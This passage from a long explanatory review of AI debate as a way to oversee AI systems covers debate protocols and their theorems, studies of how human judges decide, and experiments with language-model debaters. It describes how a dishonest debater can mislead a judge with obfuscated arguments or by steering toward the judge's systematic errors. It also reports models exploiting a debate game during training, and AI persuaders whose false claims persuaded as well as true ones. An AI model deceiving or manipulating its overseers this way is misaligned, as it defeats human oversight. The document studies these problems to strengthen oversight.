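They were more worried about the physics problems, because they thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones. They partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps when it was less than half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. This is good evidence that the problem arises outside cryptography, but weaker evidence about how common it is, because, according to the discussion of their post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

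Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only compute in polynomial time, we can trust debate only on questions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins. In theory, a second debater would then add very little to what one adviser could do with a written proof.

### Making the debater write everything down

Bob can find the error if Alice has to write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, around this requirement. Bob checks every step, even if there are 1,000, and names one that he says is wrong. The judge then checks only that step.

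Their theorem covers any question that someone could settle in a polynomial number of steps, including steps that call for human judgement. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and does little more work than answering the question would take. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The RSA-2048 trick fails because Alice would have to write out her search for factors, which by trial division would take more than 10^300 steps.

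The drawback is that the honest side has to write everything down too. A programmer debating whether her code works would need to document every line fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The debaters also have to predict accurately what a person would say about each step.

Another version of debate allows for uncertain judgements, since people often disagree. In an example from the paper, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see the flaw. In this version, the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring this as close to 100% as desired.

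This version requires that small changes in people's answers don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion may shift by at most K points, where K is some modest number. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements, although proofs like this usually aren't designed to keep such numbers small.

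### Putting a probability on every part

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice keep her argument short and gave Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the error. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the parts are to be true.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
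4. They repeat this with the part she picked, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error, provided she is right about its direction, and Bob loses the same number.

Suppose Alice splits an argument into ten parts, then splits every part into ten twice more, so that there are 1,000 steps with one hidden error. Bob gives each of the first ten parts a 10% chance of containing the error, each part at the next level 1%, and each final step 0.1%. The step Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate was wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point and she gains almost nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the error is, which she doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

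The theorem shows that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is *stable*. It also shows that Bob always has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, even if nobody can settle the parts she has chosen. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts.

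An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 out of 60 studies support it, ten of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A 1% doubt about each study can therefore cause at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion, so the argument has a stability parameter of 4. An argument with ten parts that fails if any one of them is false has a parameter of 10. With three levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/256 when the parameter is 4, but only 1/10,000 when it is 10. Because the second payoff is so small, Bob needs much more precise estimates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

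The protocol rejects a correct argument if every way of splitting it into parts is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject a true answer than approve a false one. They also think people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many vague judgements. That seems right for a review of drug trials, but less so for a mathematical proof, which usually fails if any step is wrong.

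Buhl and colleagues based their safety case on this newer protocol. Its main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and fixed. The corrected version is from July 2026.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find Bob's strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to play the two roles on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training teaches, and argue that the models' size isn't the only reason. But a model this small may be unable to play the game, and in runs without training the estimator sometimes didn't even output a valid probability.

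### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, returned to debaters with unlimited computing power and asked how many bits of the debate and the question the judge has to read. Their theorem says that any problem which debates of polynomial length can settle needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (The logarithm grows by one each time the length doubles.)

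The proof is another kind of cross-examination. Alice writes out the whole calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do, and Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with 1,000 steps, the judge reads 13 bits, ten for the pointer and three for the result and inputs.

The paper estimates that a judge needs to read around 20 bits to decide a question that is a million bits long, but its formula gives 23 if the calculation has a million steps and 43 if it has a trillion, which is still very few. A judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer can depend on every bit of a million-bit input requires reading at least 20 bits, and choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps.

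These numbers don't translate directly into working hours, because reading one bit takes almost no time, while deciding whether a study has a flaw may take a person all afternoon. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since it assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it open whether the judge could read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, and whether the result would hold for debates between real language models.

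### Doing without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful, so they ask what a judge can verify with only one adviser. In pure mathematics, a judge who asks one untrusted adviser random questions can also settle everything in PSPACE, a result known since about 1990. But the proof needs an exact mathematical description of every step, so it fails when some steps are human judgements, which is the theoretical reason for having a second debater.

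Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty for conclusions that are *robust*, meaning that they would survive a small share of wrong human answers. If a conclusion holds as long as no more than 1% of the answers behind it are wrong, a lying adviser has to falsify more than 1% of them to change the conclusion. A judge who checks 300 answers at random then has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. (The full protocol also has to ensure that the adviser asked the right questions.) An argument with one fatal error in 1,000 steps isn't robust, so spot checks won't protect the judge from it. An earlier result shows that no single-adviser method can work efficiently for every such computation.

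Robustness rules out conclusions that depend too heavily on a few fallible answers, as do stability and the limit on K in doubly-efficient debate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Each of these protocols reduces a large question to a few small ones, so the judge has to be right about the small ones. The theorem from 2018 and the one about how much the judge must read both assume that the judge makes no errors. Doubly-efficient debate allows people to disagree, but it defines the correct answer as whatever their judgements lead to. If nearly everyone is wrong about a step, the wrong answer counts as correct under the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that human judgement is fallible, and left open what happens if the judge answers some of the questions wrongly.

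If the judge's errors are systematic, a dishonest debater may be able to win by steering the debate towards them. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of eight handwritten numbers, and the judge always misreads a 1 as a 7. Alice claims that the total is 48. She says that the last four numbers add up to 26, then that the first two of these add up to 12, and finally that those two are 5 and 7. Each time, Bob correctly picks the half with the false subtotal. But the 7 is really a 1, which the judge misreads, so the judge rules for Alice.

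The judge reads seven of the eight numbers correctly, and Alice wins every time. If the judge instead misread 1% of numbers at random, Alice would win at most 1% of the time, because she couldn't plan for the mistake. The judge's average accuracy therefore offers little protection when errors are systematic. A liar needs only one question that the judge reliably gets wrong and a way to lead the debate to it. The halving method lets Alice lead it there, because she decides where to put the false subtotal and an honest Bob has to follow it.

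Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several jurors, which might help. If each juror independently has a 20% chance of misreading the 1, a majority vote of three is wrong 10% of the time and a vote of nine only 2% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of misreading it, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of nine 73% of the time. Adding jurors helps only if most people would get the question right and they don't all make the same mistake. Voting probably wouldn't correct a popular misconception, such as one about tariffs. Experiments can test whether real jurors' mistakes differ enough for voting to help.

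Chen and colleagues also suggest asking several people or rephrasing the question, but they use the repeated answers to make the conclusion robust. This could help when a judge has a few blind spots, because a dishonest debater would need many wrong answers instead of one.

### Where persuasion still matters

Charm doesn't help Alice in the debate about the sum, because the verdict depends only on a few additions and one number. The theorems extend this to far harder questions. If the honest debater can find the false step and the judge checks it reliably, persuasive skill makes no difference to the result.

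When debaters have limited computing power, lying isn't always harder than refuting a lie, though Irving and colleagues hoped it would be. A dishonest debater, Alice, can falsely claim in one sentence that the number RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and as far as anyone knows, her opponent Bob could need longer than the age of the universe to refute her. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate prevent her from winning this way, but the first requires the honest side to write out a complete argument, and the second requires it to find a stable one. Researchers will need experiments to find out how many of the questions people care about have such arguments.

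The second condition concerns people, and no theorem about programs can establish it. Irving and colleagues thought debate would work above some threshold of judging ability, but didn't know whether people were above it. Whether they are may depend on the question being debated. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a judge can easily see who has won a debate about the solution to a set of equations, or a game of Go. The paper also lists debates about where to have dinner and which of two immigration policies is better for society. An argument about immigration may come down to whether some hardship is worth some benefit, and a judge may be as open to persuasion on that as on the original question.

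Some knowledge may not break down into checkable steps. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because part of their confidence comes from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right about how an iceberg will float but be unable to offer the judge much evidence beyond her confidence, and a dishonest debater can imitate that confidence.

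## Do human judges decide on the merits?

The debate protocols from complexity theory all end with a person answering a small question correctly. An ideal test of how well people do this in real contests would have different advocates argue the same case before many judges, with the right answer known to the researchers. Studies of courts and public debates lack a known right answer, so they can show how much the advocate matters when the facts are alike, or whether the winners used arguments that other people find strong, but not how often the right side won.

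### Murder defendants and their lawyers

From April 1993, the courts in Philadelphia gave every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. A clerk kept the rota, so the kind of lawyer first assigned to a defendant did not depend on the alleged crime. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used the rota to compare 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

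Many defendants changed lawyers after the draw, for example because the public defenders had once represented a witness. Only 59.2% of defendants assigned a public defender in the draw still had one at their formal arraignment, and 15.5% of the others had one by then. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with could mislead, because those in more serious cases might be more likely to switch. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as originally drawn, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching. Of the defendants assigned appointed lawyers in the draw, 26.2% received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. The draw raised the share who had a public defender by 43.7 percentage points, so the 6.7-point gap implies that having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 6.7 / 0.437, or about 15 points.

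After adjusting for criminal record, charges and other differences, they estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points (62%) and expected time in prison by 2.6 years (24%). They also estimated that murder convictions fell by 11 percentage points (19%), but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant only in their preferred analysis, and not after a correction for the number of outcomes they tested. The chance of being convicted on at least one charge hardly changed.

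If a defendant would get life with one lawyer and a shorter sentence with another, at most one of those sentences can be right. A 16-point effect means this was true of at least 16% of the defendants whose lawyer depended on the draw. But nobody knows which defendants were guilty, so the study can't show which lawyers got more accurate outcomes.

It also doesn't show that the better speaker wins. Public defenders' clients were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, which avoids a contest over guilt. Anderson and Heaton could not separate the effect of better plea bargains from that of better trials. The lawyers also differed greatly in how well they could prepare. Appointed lawyers received $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, however many hours they worked. The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own money for expert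 witnesses. If an investigator finds a new witness, the court hears more evidence, and a different verdict may well be a better one.

Philadelphia's fees were unusually low, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Anderson and Heaton mention two studies of less serious crimes. In one, of the American federal courts, public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16%. In the other, from Nevada, each additional year of a defender's experience reduced them by 1.7%.

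### What else sways jurors and judges

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 American criminal trials what verdict they would have given. The judges agreed with the juries about 78% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge would have convicted someone the jury acquitted. Kalven and Zeisel thought jurors' sympathies mattered mainly when the evidence was close.

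Judges and juries who heard the same evidence usually reached the same conclusion, which suggests that the evidence largely determines the verdict in most trials. But both convicted most defendants, so they would often have agreed by chance. They also heard the same lawyers, and a lawyer who misled the jury may have misled the judge too.

Judges have biases of their own. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reviewed experiments and field studies and concluded that judges rely heavily on intuition and sometimes favour sympathetic litigants, although they resist some errors that ordinary adults make.

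Bail and parole decisions can be partly checked, because people can later find out whether a released person was arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on statistical tools that predict rearrest. They write that irrelevant factors, such as a defendant's demeanour and the judge's fatigue, may influence a human prediction. However, studies comparing judges with these tools have had mixed results, partly because nobody can observe what people kept in custody would have done if released.

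### Winning over an audience

University tournaments try to limit how much judges' own knowledge and opinions affect their decisions. Under the WUDC manual, judges should assess a debate as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would, meaning someone who follows public affairs, lacks specialist knowledge and has no fixed view of the motion. This may reduce the influence of judges' prior beliefs, but it also means that a false claim can succeed if such a voter would believe it.

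The audience at Intelligence Squared, an American series of live debates between experts, has no such instructions. Its members vote for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the side whose share has grown more wins. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) describes a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", in which the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. In 30% of the debates, the two sides' gains differed by less than 10 points. This way of scoring can favour the less popular side, because a side that starts with 70% of the votes can't gain more than 30 points.

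Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what the speakers argued from how they put it in 118 of these debates. Their program worked as follows:

1. It divided each debate into about 14 topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty.
2. It counted features of the wording, including pronouns, questions, hedges and emotional words.
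3. It labelled each topic as strong or weak for each side. Nobody told it the right labels. It inferred them from the wording, having learned from other debates which combinations of wording and strength went with winning.
4. It predicted the winner of a debate that it had not seen.

The program predicted the winner correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a version that used only the wording and 58.5% for one that used only applause and laughter. Wang and colleagues concluded that the content of the arguments plays a crucial role in who wins.

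The numbers support this only weakly. The difference between 73.7% and 66.1% is nine debates out of 118. The program also needed provisional labels to start from, and it did best when these were based on how often each side raised a topic. With random labels, its accuracy was 67.8%, only two debates better than wording alone. Wang and colleagues did not find the differences between starting points significant, but a real difference would be hard to detect with so few debates.

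A "strong" topic in this study is also a persuasive one, but not necessarily a good reason. One of the study's examples is the gory details of a murder, which help supporters of the death penalty whether or not those details justify an execution.

Three people also rated the topics in 20 of the debates. Among the topics that made sense to them, they rated 44.4% as strong for the winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. This is better evidence that audiences respond to content, because the raters didn't know who had won. But the raters often disagreed (their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also read the arguments in the speakers' own words, so good phrasing may have impressed both them and the audience.

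Winners were also better at choosing what to talk about. When they changed the subject, 61.4% of the time they moved to a topic the program rated as strong for them, compared with 53.6% for losers. Van Eemeren would call this strategic manoeuvring. It can be fair, but it doesn't make a side's answer more likely to be right.

The tournament rules and the Intelligence Squared vote both measure merit as judges, audiences and raters perceive it. These people may all share the same mistaken beliefs, so neither measure provides an independent check on who was right.

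### Judging an argument by its conclusion

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. In the first, people said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated arguments for these claims. The good arguments gave relevant statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

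People rated the good arguments higher than the bad ones, but the difference between their ratings of arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was about three times as large. Stating their beliefs first may have caused this by making people think these beliefs were supposed to count. Half of the participants in the second experiment therefore rated the arguments first, but this made no apparent difference.

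The third experiment included arguments whose evidence pointed both ways. For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann arranged essentially the same sentences in two orders, one leading to a left-wing conclusion and the other to a right-wing one. People gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics. Both versions contained the same evidence, so the evidence can't explain the difference in ratings.

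Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration and asylum.

It can still be sensible to trust an argument more because its conclusion fits what one already believes. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims About Which They Hold* points out that readers can reasonably use well-founded beliefs to judge whether new information is plausible. Suppose a judge has good grounds for being 90% sure that a bridge is safe. She then reads an inspection report that would be three times as likely if the bridge were unsafe. Her odds that it is safe should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which leaves her 75% sure. If her original confidence came from a rumour, however, she should not have been 90% sure to begin with, and the same calculation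 would leave her too confident.

The experiments also leave some room for optimism about debate. People rated arguments about divisive subjects, and no opponent was there to point out that one of the arguments was circular. An opponent's reply might lead judges to give more weight to the quality of an argument. Prior beliefs may also sway judges less on questions such as how long a passport takes to arrive, since few judges hold strong beliefs about them.

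### When one correct person convinces the rest

If Mercier and Sperber are right that people assess others' arguments more carefully than their own, people should often recognise a good argument they would not have found themselves.

Psychologists have tested this with a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A, or the A and the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 4 could.

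David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this kind in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 75% of groups of five or six did. Voting would not have produced this result, because if five students each have a 9% chance of being right, a majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Even if one correct member always convinced the others, only about 40% of the groups would have started with one, so some groups probably worked out the answer together. The study had only 20 groups, so these percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to be luck.

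Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) set out four conditions under which a correct minority should prevail in a group. The group needs a shared system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. A member who is right needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was usually enough for a group to solve a mathematics problem.

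Schopenhauer's geologist failed because his audience couldn't recognise the right answer, and experts can face the same difficulty in court.

Unlike debaters in front of a judge, people in these groups also had no reason to keep defending the wrong cards. The results are arguably better evidence for joint inquiry than for competitive debate. But they show that people can abandon a confident first answer when someone gives them a reason they can check for themselves.

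### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the three about political opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

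The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people towards the policy, relative to the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

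The debaters included four world champions, and they had good reason to try hard, since they had voted on which policies to argue for and the most persuasive could win £1,000. Many later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

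Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading is less reassuring for judged debate than for politics, because a judge normally decides as soon as the debate ends.

The AI models' advantage seems to have come mostly from writing more. They replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models' checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

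People can be persuaded without being misled. The policies had no agreed right answer, so a shift of 13 points may have moved people toward a well-informed opinion or away from one. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the humans, while others were far less accurate. People who change their minds because they have learned 30 relevant facts may be responding to the merits.

Worryingly, accuracy seemed to make little difference. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's belief that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers didn't randomly assign persuaders to tell the truth or lie, so they can't say exactly how much a falsehood reduces persuasion, but these listeners could not have been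 relied on to penalise falsehoods.

The judges also heard only one side, as in consultancy. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, but a human who writes 54 words at a time could not answer 37 claims in 14 minutes. An AI opponent could write as much as the first AI, but the judge might then have 74 claims to consider. Limiting the length and speed of replies looks more promising because it brought the AI models level with the best humans, although it would not by itself make the remaining claims true.

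### Where the merits are likeliest to decide

Judges are most likely to decide on the merits when they can check the answer once somebody explains it. In the four-card puzzle, for example, a correct minority can win over a confident majority without any special charm. It is much harder to check whether a murder defendant intended to kill, and whether a country should admit more refugees also depends on what the judge values.

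Verdicts also seem more reliable when the judge has no attachment to either answer, though the evidence for this is less direct. Deans-Browne and Singmann studied political claims that many people care about. Their results show that beliefs can outweigh the quality of an argument on such subjects, but not how much the effect shrinks on subjects people care less about. A judge can also have a mistaken belief about a subject she doesn't care about, as most people do about the four cards, but she may be more willing to give it up.

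Evenly matched advocates also help judges decide on the merits, and the results from Philadelphia suggest that they need to be equal in preparation as well as eloquence. But equality isn't enough if the judge is prejudiced or can't check the deciding point, and even two excellent lawyers may then leave her no closer to a sound decision.

AI debate can supply equally matched advocates, and many technical questions don't arouse strong feelings. Making the answer checkable is harder, because people would want AI help mostly on questions they can't check on their own.

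## Does AI debate make judges more accurate?

AI debate has made judges more accurate in some experiments, but has made no difference or made them less accurate in others. The effect depends largely on whether the judge lacked evidence or lacked the ability to reason about it. Researchers have mostly tested debate by instructing existing language models to argue, without training them to win.

### Missing evidence and missing understanding

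In the first experiments, people wrote the arguments. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges more accurate at answering hard reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text. A year later, Michael and colleagues tested debates about stories that judges could see only through the debaters' quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debates between AI models could also help judges who couldn't see the text.

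Debate had mixed results when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let AI judges see the same material as the debaters. It offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or when the judge and debaters were the same model.

The difference between an information gap and a capability gap may explain these results. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, and the story mentions in passing that he had the pumps tested the night before. A judge who can't see the story needs that sentence. Once a debater quotes it, she can work out the rest herself, and a search engine that found the sentence would have helped her just as much. A judge who has read the story has seen the sentence but missed its importance. One debater has to convince her that testing the pumps implies the captain knew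 about the leak, while the other says that captains test their pumps every week. To choose between them, she needs the same kind of judgement that failed her when she read the story.

### A critic for answers the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case in May 2026, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

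Because the proposers were usually right, the researchers scored judges on *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. It starts from a score for how well the judge identifies one kind of answer, such as wrong answers:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 score for wrong answers combines hits (wrong answers the judge rejects), false alarms (right answers it rejects) and misses (wrong answers it approves). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for right answers.

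For example, suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 score is 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that approves 68 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the wrong ones is also 80% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.71.

The table shows how many percentage points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge had checked the answer for itself in samples of correct verdicts.

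| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

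Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. It had no detectable effect in the other two, although the experiment could have missed gains of three to five points. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so the gains in the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

In those three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This matters for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

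Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models found checking easier than solving in every pairing, but that isn't enough. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than its judge when the judge saw only the answer, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge.

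The judge also has to verify the critic's objection. If the critic says that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge should work through the code with an empty list instead of summarising what each side has said and picking a side without checking. The gpt-oss judge checked far fewer answers when a critic was present, even though its instructions told it to work through an example.

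The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A judge that accepted a better critic's answers without checking them would also have improved. The successful judges scored within three points of their critics' own macro-F1, roughly where blind trust would have put them. Checking should beat blind trust when a critic is misleading, but nobody had instructed these critics to argue against their own assessments.

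Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. One good objection may be enough when the judge can test it immediately. Rebuttals may still help in training, which the researchers didn't study, or in disputes where the first objection is hard to assess.

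On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not help the way adding a critic did. It made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one. Two independent advisers outperformed debate in the experiment on disagreement resolution, but the debaters there had to keep defending fixed sides.

Debate also helps less when the judge does well without it. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model raised its macro-F1 after consultancy from 69.2% to 80.5%, but after debate only from 83.3% to 83.7%, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to about three. Simplifying the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own answer, and Elasky and colleagues found that removing this and other cautions raised the consultancy score by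 eight points. About half of the original 14-point advantage therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy score.

### People judging unfamiliar claims

People supervising an AI system may hold mistaken beliefs as well as lack knowledge. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, using some judges with mainstream views and others who were sceptical. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. AI judges with personas modelled on people's beliefs were more accurate than both human judges and AI judges without personas. But many people already had strong opinions on these subjects, and each participant judged more than one debate, so one debate could have influenced the next verdict.

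In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, and gave each person only one debate. The study had 507 participants across five experiments. They proceeded as follows:

1. Participants said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft.
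2. They chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. One such pair was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them.
3. They read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy instead.
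4. They chose between the specific statements again.

The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with the wrong general belief. Accuracy could therefore start below 50%, and the figures don't describe the general public.

The published percentages match these numbers of people:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
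| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.25%) | 39 (48.75%) | 16 | 18 |

More people changed their answer after consultancy than after debate, but they switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. We would expect this if people tended to believe whichever side the consultant took. After a debate, 19 of the 23 people who changed their answer switched to the correct one. The rise in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests).

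This shows that debate improved on the judges' first answers, but not that it made them reliable. If all 92 judges had guessed, a result at least as far from half as the 53 correct answers would occur about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

Final accuracy is also not clearly higher after debate than after consultancy. The difference is 8.9 points, with a confidence interval from about −6 to +24, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.29. Comparing the changes in accuracy is more favourable to debate, since accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the debate group and fell by 2.5 in the consultancy group. A simple test of that difference gives p = 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

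Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered on their own before discussing it with others. Adding them strengthens the evidence that judges who see a debate do better than chance. In total, 190 of 324 answers were correct (58.6%), and guessing would produce a result this far from 50% only about 0.2% of the time. The difference from consultancy is still not significant (p = 0.11), partly because only 80 people had a consultancy.

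After debate, these judges were therefore probably somewhat more accurate than chance, but they were wrong about four times in ten. Accuracy improved most among those who started with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly above chance.

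Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. After debates, confidence was some guide to accuracy. In a larger pool of judges, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85 out of 100 confident. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and check the rest further, but only 28% of the verdicts met that threshold.

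### Are models more persuasive when they believe what they say?

The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so participants couldn't check the debaters' facts. In the supersonic debate, one debater said Concorde began commercial service in 1976, while the other said nobody could ban something that didn't functionally exist. A reader who remembered Concorde would have known whom to believe, but on a subject such as mirror-image molecules, most people had only the debaters' claims to go on.

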